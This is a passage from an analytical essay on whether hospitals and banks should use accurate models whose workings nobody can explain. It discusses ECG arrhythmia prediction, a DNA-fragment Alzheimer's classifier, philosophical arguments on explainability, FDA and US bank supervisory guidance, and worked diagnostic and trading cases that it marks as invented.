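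The model ranked American patients well in both versions. A hospital abroad can probably trust it to rank patients by risk, but should recalibrate the risk percentages on its own patients.

The slur itself predicted arrhythmias in America. In Taiwan the effect was in the same direction but not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few cardiac arrests.

### Scattered scars as an explanation

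A heartbeat spreads through the heart muscle as a wave of electricity. Obermeyer and colleagues imagine a flat sheet of heart cells with small obstacles scattered across it. Each obstacle splits the wave, so it moves in more directions the further it travels. A lead aligned with the wave's original path therefore records less and less of it. On the tracing, the beat would fade gradually instead of ending sharply.

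The obstacles could be fibrosis, deposits of non-conducting collagen between heart cells. Doctors associate fibrosis with arrhythmias, so it could cause both the slur and the deaths. It could also explain the leftward tilt, because one branch of the heart's electrical conduction system is especially thin and scattered scars would probably interrupt it first.

The hypothesis is very coherent, but so far the sheet of cells is only a thought experiment. The physical evidence comes from heart MRI scans that a small number of the Swedish patients happened to have. Reviewers who did not know the patients' predicted risk looked for faint, widespread areas where the contrast dye lingers, which is usually a sign of fibrosis. They found these areas significantly more often in the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk. *The reinvention of medicine with AI*, a slide deck by Obermeyer and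 Gossen, reports them in 33% of the high-risk patients and none of the others.

This is encouraging but limited. Doctors don't order heart MRIs at random, so these patients may not resemble the rest. The comparison was also between patients with high and low predicted risk, not between patients with and without the slur. Since the slur accounts for only a small part of the predicted risk, fibrosis could be common in high-risk patients and have nothing to do with the slur. These scans also often miss faint, diffuse fibrosis, so a clear scan hardly counts against the hypothesis, which still needs a test that could disprove it.

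The researchers also found that models given any single lead had nearly as high an AUROC as the full model, and took this to suggest a process spread throughout the heart muscle. The result is weak evidence for this because all 12 leads record the same heartbeat, and six of them, including aVL, can be calculated from two independent measurements. A scar in one place would also show up in many leads.

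Referee 1 considered the fibrosis idea plausible but wanted it clearly labelled as speculative, and the researchers rewrote the passage to emphasise this. A biopsy, in which a doctor removes a small piece of heart muscle, would be a much better test than MRI. According to Obermeyer and Gossen's slides, work to link ECGs to biopsies is under way in Lund. If the hypothesis is right, patients with the slur should have more collagen than patients of the same age and ejection fraction without it. Another test could be a computer simulation of the heart, in which scattered scars should reproduce the slur but a blockage in a single branch of the wiring should not.

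### Would the flagged patients benefit?

Some of the Swedish patients already had defibrillators, so Obermeyer and colleagues checked whether these patients died less often than expected. Their regression builds the expected yearly rate of sudden death for a high-risk patient with a defibrillator from three parts:

0.45% (baseline) + 6.39 (high-risk ECG) − 0.19 (has a defibrillator) = 6.65%

The actual rate was 3.62 percentage points lower, a reduction of 54.4%. But doctors had chosen who got the devices, so the difference might reflect their choice of patients. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to patients with a low ejection fraction, for whom randomised trials had already measured the benefit. The method gave a reduction of 67.5%, within the trials' range of 50% to 88%.

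The figures for deaths from all causes suggest that selection is a bigger problem than this check implies. High-risk patients with defibrillators were 12.6 percentage points less likely to die of any cause than the regression predicted, but only 3.6 points less likely to die suddenly. Defibrillators don't prevent deaths from cancer or pneumonia, so they are unlikely to explain the other 9 points unless the death certificates missed many arrhythmias.

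The problem is clearer among patients whose ECGs were not high-risk. The regression implies that about 5.0% of those without a defibrillator died within a year, compared with 0.9% of those with one. But only about 0.45% of those without a defibrillator died suddenly, so the device can't have produced a gap of 4 percentage points. Presumably doctors avoid implanting defibrillators in people who are likely to die soon of something else.

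The paper treats the lower overall mortality as a reason to be more confident that the deaths were preventable, but it looks more like a reason to doubt the 54.4%. The old trials may also be an unreliable reference, since idw's *Plötzlicher Herztod* (2026), a German press notice, reports that new data cast doubt on routinely using defibrillators after a heart attack.

The researchers themselves warn about unmeasured differences between the patients and call a randomised trial crucial. Sumeet Chugh, a cardiac arrest specialist who was not involved, told Scientific American that much more research is needed before doctors use such findings to select people for defibrillators. Obermeyer told Congress that his team was already starting to test the model with Providence, a large American health system. The team also plans to run the model on stored ECGs in Sweden, America and Taiwan, then have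 a sample of high-risk patients and some low-risk ones wear a monitor for two to four weeks. According to HCPLive's *New AI Tool May Effectively Predict Sudden Cardiac Arrest Risk* (2026), doctors will notify the patients the model flags. The monitoring will show whether the model can predict arrhythmias, but not whether defibrillators save these patients' lives.

A trial could test that question. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* describes a randomised trial of a different ECG model. Among patients with high-risk ECGs, 0.2% died of cardiac causes with the alert system and 2.4% without it. The size of the effect is very uncertain, and the researchers could not fully explain how the alerts prevented deaths.

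A successful defibrillator trial wouldn't settle the fibrosis question either, because a defibrillator stops an arrhythmia whatever its cause. The trial would show that the model finds the right patients, but not what causes their arrhythmias. To test the mechanism by intervening, researchers would have to reduce the fibrosis and see whether the slur and the arrhythmias became less common.

### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

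The Alzheimer's finding that Goodfire and Prima Mente published in January 2026 has not got as far. They studied the model's internals, which pointed to the length of DNA fragments in the blood as the signal. They then built a simple classifier that didn't need the model. They calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of unusually short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome, and kept 11 of the resulting 2,478 candidates.

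They chose these 11 using data from only 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's. With 30 times as many candidate measures as people, some will separate patients from healthy people by luck. Goodfire reduced this risk by repeating the selection on 100 random resamples and keeping only the measures selected at least 90 times. But every resample drew on the same 81 people, so a measure that worked only in that group would still keep being selected.

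The separate group of 25 was therefore the real test. The table compares the fragment-length classifier with others built the same way from two previously reported kinds of signal.

| Features used | AUROC on 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
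| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Goodfire concludes that fragment length generalises better than the older signals. That may be true, but with 25 people the intervals overlap too much to show it. Narrowing the first interval to about 0.05 on either side would take roughly 380 people.

Although researchers have measured the slur in hundreds of thousands of ECGs, it explains little of its model's accuracy. Fragment length may explain much of what Pleiades does, but researchers have measured it in very few people.

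The way a laboratory handles blood can also change the fragments, and testing more people would not solve this problem. Blood cells keep dying after a nurse draws the sample. If a tube stands for hours before anyone separates the cells from the fluid, white blood cells burst and release long pieces of DNA into the fluid. Suppose the patients' tubes came by courier from a memory clinic, while the healthy volunteers gave blood next door to the laboratory. Fragment length could then distinguish the two groups very well even if it had no connection to Alzheimer's.

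Goodfire sensibly guarded against this by having the classifier rank the regions within each person instead of using the lengths themselves, so a change that affects every region equally makes no difference. Ranking would not remove a change that affects some regions more than others, for example if enzymes in a tube left waiting cut loosely packed DNA faster than tightly packed DNA.

The separate group differed from the first in age, method of diagnosis and possibly sample collection and sequencing, which makes it a better test than a random split. But it came from OPTIMA, which was also an Oxford project, and if both studies handled patients' samples differently from volunteers', the same artefact could appear in both. The classifier scored 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, no better than guessing. Goodfire takes this as a hint that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's, but the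 result would be just as likely if the Parkinson's researchers had handled all their samples the same way.

The companies are also reporting on their own products, Prima Mente's model and Goodfire's platform for studying models, and both gain if the finding holds up. They acknowledge that establishing a biological mechanism would need experiments they haven't done. They say validation in larger groups is under way, but a laboratory with no stake in either company should repeat the work.

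That laboratory could begin without patients, by drawing several tubes of blood from each of a few dozen healthy people. It would process one tube from each person immediately, leave the others standing for different lengths of time, and run the classifier on all of them. If the classifier rates the blood that stood longest as more like Alzheimer's, the fragments at least partly reflect the delay in processing.

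## Deciding whether to use an accurate model without an accepted explanation

Confirming a new mechanism can take years, and a hospital or bank usually has to decide whether to use the model long before then. Some philosophers think good evidence that a model works is enough to justify using it, while others think nobody should make important decisions with a model they can't understand.

### The precedent of paracetamol

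Doctors have used paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine is right to use treatments whose mechanism is unknown when there is good evidence that they work. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, cite London and use paracetamol as their example. They argue that people trust a drug mainly because of the trials it has passed and the institutions that approved it.

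London's argument assumes that the point of medicine is for patients to do better, and that a trial can show they do without anyone knowing why. Both assumptions are hard to deny, but the comparison between drugs and diagnostic models is weak. Drug trials measure what happens to patients who take the drug, whereas the evidence for a diagnostic model is often its accuracy on stored records. For example, nobody has yet run a defibrillator trial for the heart-tracing model. London's argument would support using that model after a successful trial, but it gives much less support to a model whose only evidence is a high AUROC.

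Understanding a system isn't enough to make people trust it either. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent algorithm for allocating donated organs. It weighs all the right factors but then lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car, so nobody who looked at how it works would trust it.

### The case for models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin drew the opposite conclusion in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) quotes her main argument, that an explanation capturing everything a model computes would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. She concludes that any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and that people should use a model they can read when the stakes are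 high.

An explanation that is wrong in places may be harmless. A street map shows the width of every road incorrectly, but people can still use it to get home. Hatherley and colleagues make a similar point about science, which relies on idealised models that are literally false. But the user of a post-hoc explanation doesn't know which parts are wrong.

Babic and colleagues give a geometric reason for this. LIME fits a straight line to a curve, which the line can follow closely near one point but not everywhere. Two people refused a loan by the same model can therefore get different weights for the same factors. Babic and colleagues call this rationalisation, which seems too harsh, since debt can matter more for one applicant than for another. The explanation is misleading when someone uses it to predict the effect of a large change, such as a doubled income.

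A better reply to Rudin is that there may be no readable model accurate enough for images, text or genetic data. Babic and colleagues make this point, although they favour simple models where they work. A readable model also doesn't settle the medical question. A readable version of the simulated kidney model would still have used insulin to predict kidney disease, but a reviewer would have seen this at once, without having to trust SHAP, and could have asked what insulin was standing in for.

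Rudin's argument for using readable models holds wherever they are only slightly less accurate than complex ones. Before accepting that a complex model is necessary, a reviewer should ask the developer for the best readable model trained on the same data.

### Is an approximate explanation better than none?

In 2021 Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and Cohen called post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" that gives doctors only "ersatz" understanding, because a doctor who reads one learns about the simpler model that produced it but believes she understands the original. Hatherley and colleagues reject their overall conclusion but cite an experiment in which explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models.

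Hatherley and colleagues argue that an approximation can still be useful. In one experiment they cite, people with explanations were better at predicting how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. In another, radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the model's output alone. They also argue that critics apply a double standard, because people rely on human experts even though the reasons experts give often don't match how they reached their judgement. They acknowledge that explanations can make users trust a model too much, but think developers can reduce this, for example by making users wait 30 seconds or decide for themselves before they see the model's advice.

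Some explanations help some users, as the experiments with reviewers showed, but a hospital has to measure whether a particular explanation helps. Demanding more explanation from a model than from a doctor is partly a double standard, but a hospital can question a doctor about a case and learn over the years when to doubt her.

The defence also covers less than its title suggests. Hatherley and colleagues define post-hoc explanations as approximations built from a model's record of inputs and outputs. A heat map or a SHAP chart is at least derived from the model. A paragraph written by a language model that had no access to the diagnostic model doesn't approximate that model, so the defence doesn't apply to it.

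In one of their own examples, a manager rejects an improvement to the company's computer systems and says there is no money for it. This is true, so it is a good justification, but his actual reason is that the change would affect his own job. If someone spends six months raising the money, he will still say no, and their work will have been wasted.

### Justifying the decision instead

Babic and colleagues distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which show that the act is right. A man who donates blood to get a free test for an infection has a motivating reason but not a good normative one, because he could see his doctor without putting anyone else at risk. They argue that post-hoc explanations are meant to give the model's motivating reasons but usually don't, so people should ask for normative reasons instead.

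Their main example is Tom, who needs a kidney and is low in the queue. He would learn little from a SHAP chart about whether his place is fair. A justification would compare how much he and the others need a kidney and how likely each transplant is to succeed, and would show whether the process ignored things that should never count, such as race. They compare this to an appeals court, which checks whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound without trying to discover what actually led her to the decision.

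This argument is persuasive for dividing up scarce organs. It helps less with a diagnosis, which is either correct or not. The normative reason for treating someone for pneumonia is that she probably has it. If the model's output is the only evidence, the justification for treating her depends entirely on how reliable the model is for patients like her.

The court comparison has a further weakness. Babic and colleagues mention a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor and favours the police. If she writes excellent opinions, an appeals court that reads them one at a time will never notice her bias, which would show up only in a comparison of many cases. Babic and colleagues, who are sceptical of automating justifications, also want people to examine the overall distribution of outcomes. In practice, that may be the most important part of their proposal, because a language model can write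 sound-looking normative reasons for almost any single decision.

### Where the positions conflict

None of these writers wants hospitals to use models that haven't been shown to work. Their disagreements matter most in the following situations.

#### When conditions change

A paracetamol tablet's chemistry stays the same, but the meaning of a model's inputs can change. Suppose a new drug replaces insulin for half of the patients with diabetes. The kidney model would immediately lower their predicted risk, although their kidneys are no healthier. A hospital that knew the model relied on insulin use, and why, could act the day the drug arrived, while one that knew only the model's accuracy would not discover the problem until the missed patients became ill.

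Giving that warning requires a faithful explanation but no new biological knowledge. An unfaithful explanation could do harm, because a hospital that wrongly believed the model relied on blood pressure would watch the wrong measurement. Someone who holds London's view can reply that regulators also monitor drugs after approval. This is a good answer only if outcomes appear quickly rather than after, say, ten years.

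#### When one case looks wrong

A model's accuracy is an average, and a doctor has to decide about one patient. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question she is right 80% of the time and the model 90%, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right:

- the model is right and she is wrong: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
- she is right and the model is wrong: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

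The model is therefore right in 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69% of their disagreements. If she knows nothing else, she should follow the model when they disagree, though she will be wrong in almost a third of those cases.

An explanation is useful here if it helps her pick out that third. The attribution that revealed a brain-scan model's reliance on an eyeball would help, but a fluent paragraph that is equally convincing whether the model is right or wrong would not. A second test, such as a biopsy, is usually better than either, because its result doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer or how well anyone can describe that process. Explanations matter much less when a cheap second test is available.

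#### What the patient or customer is owed

Babic and colleagues think people affected by a decision have a right to a justification but not to an explanation, and they apply this to loans as well as organ allocation. This seems wrong for loans, because an applicant can use the actual reason for the decision to correct an error or pay off a debt, and US law entitles her to that reason.

A patient needs to know how likely her diagnosis is, what the alternatives are and what the treatment might do to her. She can seldom use the fact that a model responded to a patch of grey on her scan. Sometimes the question is whether to tell her the result at all. Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts when patients will die, where explaining the calculation would not relieve the distress the prediction might cause.

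A hospital shouldn't give a patient an invented explanation of why a model works. It can honestly say that it doesn't know why, and tell her how often the model is right.

### What the FDA's software guidance requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical software that counts as a device. The law exempts some software that helps professionals make decisions. The current guidance on this exemption, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January and replaced a version that was only 23 days old. To be exempt, software has to meet four criteria:

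1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart tracings and DNA sequences.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment without replacing her judgement.
4. It enables her to review the basis for its recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

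Under the first criterion, models that analyze X-rays, ECGs or images of moles do not qualify for the exemption, however good their explanations are. The exemption is mainly relevant to software that works from records and symptoms, where a language model is most likely to write the explanation.

Software can also lose the exemption by using information that medicine hasn't accepted. FDA gives the example of a program that predicts heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If it also uses genetic variants with no established relevance to the diagnosis, it remains a device. Software that uses an untraceable input therefore faces more oversight but isn't banned.

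For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the required inputs, how they developed the algorithm, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient and anything missing or unexpected. Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the criterion, because the professional probably won't have time to review this information. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's note on the earlier January version, criticises FDA for not making clear when a decision is "time critical". The current version at least gives examples, such as predicting a heart problem within the next 24 hours.

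A fluent but unfaithful explanation could probably appear to satisfy the fourth criterion. Suppose a program recommends an antibiotic mainly because of which clinic the patient came from, and a language model adds a paragraph that matches her symptoms to a guideline. The developer can supply every document on FDA's list, and the doctor can review the paragraph and find it sound. The program would not actually meet the criterion, because FDA says the stated inputs shouldn't omit material information. But the recommendations for this criterion don't include an experiment that would reveal the omission. FDA suggests usability testing in some cases, but a well-written false explanation would probably do well in a test of whether doctors can understand it.

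If the guideline clearly supports the recommended antibiotic, the doctor has a good reason to prescribe it, whatever led the model to recommend it. The argument for justifiability is strongest in such cases, and an untraceable explanation does less harm. If the guideline allows five antibiotics, the explanation makes an arbitrary choice among them look reasoned.

The guidance is not legally binding, although the statute behind it is.

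### What US bank supervisors require

On 17 April, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 letter that American banks had checked their models against. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with two other agencies, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for not following it, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

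Under this guidance, a bank doesn't need an accepted economic theory for its model. Checking the theory may be important for some models, but for others the agencies consider "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" more practical. This change of emphasis is sensible for trading signals, because published theories have been poor predictors of which signals would last.

A bank could also easily file an unfaithful explanation, such as a SHAP chart included as its interpretability measure, because the passage on conceptual soundness doesn't tell it to test whether the chart is faithful. The main safeguard is what the agencies call "effective challenge", critical analysis by independent experts with enough standing in the bank to get things changed. Such an expert would catch the problem by altering the inputs and rerunning the model, but might miss it by only reading the file.

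The guidance does not cover generative AI. If a conventional model scores loan applicants and a language model writes up the reasons, the guidance applies only to the scoring model. The agencies still expect banks to decide on suitable controls for generative AI tools themselves. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced plans for a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

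The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners published on 4 November, deals mostly with generative AI and AI agents. ("Super intelligence" comes from a recent executive order and here just means AI.) The OCC suggests that controls could be stricter where a failure would do more damage, however sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that drafts internal documents.

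*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists explainability among the factors a bank may use to rate the risk of each use, along with others such as whether a decision can be reversed. The framework, which creates no enforceable standards, also warns that opaque systems can make it harder to explain an outcome or notice a breach of the rules. A bank that mistook fluent text for explainability could rate a system's risk too low and then apply weaker controls to it.

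US supervisors have said little that would help a bank with an explanation it can't verify. The CFPB's circular on validating post-hoc explanations came closest, but it has since been withdrawn. Michael Hsu, a former acting head of the OCC, wants banks and regulators to take a more decision-focused approach to explaining language models, according to Central Banking's *Ex-OCC chief urges new approach to AI explainability*. That could help if it leads banks to test what changes a decision, but it could also give them a reason to stop questioning the explanations.

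Passing these rules on paper is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. The organisation has to set its own standard.

### A decision for each finding

The table assumes that the output is accurate and that the reviewer has run the tests.

| Finding | Decision | Evidence needed | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised mechanism | Use, and display the explanation | The cited factors change the output; each claim has a source; accuracy holds where suspected shortcuts don't work | Tests, sources, model version, date of the next check |
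| Story fitted afterwards | Use without displaying the explanation | The cited factors make no more difference than uncited ones; other evidence shows what the output rests on, or a trial shows that people do better | The rejected explanation, the failed test, what users see instead |
| Possible new mechanism | Restrict and monitor | The signal survives on outside data with suspected confounders measured; nobody has confirmed the mechanism | Permitted uses, limits, the condition for stopping, searches made |
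| Shortcut | Reject | Accuracy collapses when the reviewer removes the shortcut or tests where it doesn't predict the outcome | The shortcut, how the reviewer found it, other models built on the same data |

A model can belong in two rows. If the explanation is made up and nobody knows what the output is based on, the organisation should hide the explanation and restrict the model. Lenders have less freedom because they must give people reasons for refusing them credit. If they can't find accurate reasons, they have to stop using the model for refusals.

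The philosophical arguments matter only in the third row. By London's argument, a model can move from restricted to general use after a good trial, even if its mechanism is still unknown. Rudin's argument is a reason to keep looking for a readable replacement in the meantime. The Federal Reserve's guidance mentions the same two controls, limits on use and closer monitoring, for models that a bank must use before it has finished validating them.

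If a reviewer rejects a model for using a shortcut, the developer can remove the shortcut, retrain the model and submit it again. The reviewer should then repeat all the tests, because the knee X-ray models learned new shortcuts when researchers removed the old ones.

### A diagnostic case

Suppose a company offers a hospital a model that uses photographs of the back of the eye to flag people who may have undiagnosed kidney disease. All the figures in this case are invented. For one flagged patient, a language model adds the explanation that the retinal arteries are narrow, which suggests high blood pressure, a known cause of kidney damage. A specialist would find nothing wrong with this explanation.

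The hospital edits the arteries in 200 flagged photographs to a normal width, and the model stops flagging 9 of them. When the hospital makes edits of a similar size elsewhere in the same photographs, the model stops flagging 8. The model may still use the arteries as one of several interchangeable signs, but the hospital has no evidence that it does, so it treats the explanation as unsupported.

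The hospital then looks for what the model uses. The model is still accurate at a clinic that photographs everyone with the same camera, so differences between cameras probably don't explain its accuracy. When the hospital compares patients only with others of about the same age, the AUROC falls from 0.84 to 0.76, so part of the model's accuracy came from recognising older eyes. The hospital already knows its patients' ages, so that part doesn't help it, and nobody can explain the rest of the accuracy.

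The output belongs in the third row and the paragraph in the second. The hospital removes the paragraph and uses the model only to offer flagged patients a blood and urine test. Doctors may not use a clear result to cancel a test they would otherwise have ordered.

Among 10,000 patients, 300 have undiagnosed kidney disease. The model flags 800 people, of whom 180 have it. Testing 800 people at random would find about 24 cases. Testing everyone the model flags gives 620 healthy people an unnecessary blood test. The 120 patients the model misses are no worse off than before, provided that nobody takes the lack of a flag as evidence that they are healthy.

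Since every flagged patient gets a second test, the hospital learns within days whether each flag was right. It expects 45 confirmed cases among every 200 flags and decides in advance to suspend the model if fewer than 30 are confirmed, which would rarely happen by chance. It also tests 500 unflagged patients a year and expects about 6 or 7 to have the disease. A much higher number would mean the model was missing more patients than expected.

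The doctor reads on the screen that 22 or 23 of every 100 patients with this result have kidney disease, compared with 3 in 100 overall, and that nobody knows what the model responds to. The higher risk gives the patient a good reason to have the test. Dropping the explanation doesn't change the model's legal status, because software that analyses medical images is a device with or without one.

### A trading case

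Suppose the trading desk of a large US bank has a model that uses 60 facts about each company to pick shares to buy or bet against. (These figures are invented too.) The written explanation is that companies that publish their accounts late are often in trouble and investors are slow to notice.

The first test shows that the explanation correctly identifies what drives the model. When the desk replaces every company's publication delay with an average one, 70% of the trades disappear. Doing the same with other inputs removes about 10%.

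According to the theory, the effect should be stronger in companies that few analysts follow, but it is 0.41% a month in those companies and 0.43% in the others. Simple strategies such as momentum don't account for the returns either, so no recognised mechanism explains them.

The returns have a t-statistic of 3.4, which looks safe until the desk checks its log and finds that it tried 400 versions of the model. A worthless version has about a 0.067% chance of reaching 3.4 in either direction. If the versions were all worthless and independent, the chance that at least one would get there is

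1 − (1 − 0.00067)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 24%.

The desk may have found something new, or it may have been lucky. This case also belongs in the third row, but monitoring won't help as much as it did in the hospital. At a volatility of 3.5% a month, the average of 18 months of new returns has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, twice the size of the effect. The bank would need many years of returns to tell whether the effect is real, compared with a few months of monitoring for the hospital's model.

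The bank therefore has to control its risk mainly by restricting the strategy, which it limits to $20 million. Annual volatility is 3.5% × √12 ≈ 12%, or $2.4 million. Even if the signal is worthless, the desk should lose more than about $4.8 million in only one year out of 40 or so, before trading costs, and the bank can afford that.

The desk also writes down conditions for stopping that don't depend on returns. For example, if regulators shorten the deadline for publishing accounts, a delay will no longer mean what it meant in the training data, and the desk has to suspend the model and test it again. The desk knows to watch for this only because the explanation correctly showed that the model relies on delays, even though the theory attached to it failed.

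The model isn't generative, so the Federal Reserve's guidance covers it. In the validation file, the bank records the 400 attempts and lists the theory as a hypothesis that failed its first test. If the bank later sells the strategy to clients, it should leave the theory about slow investors out of the brochure.
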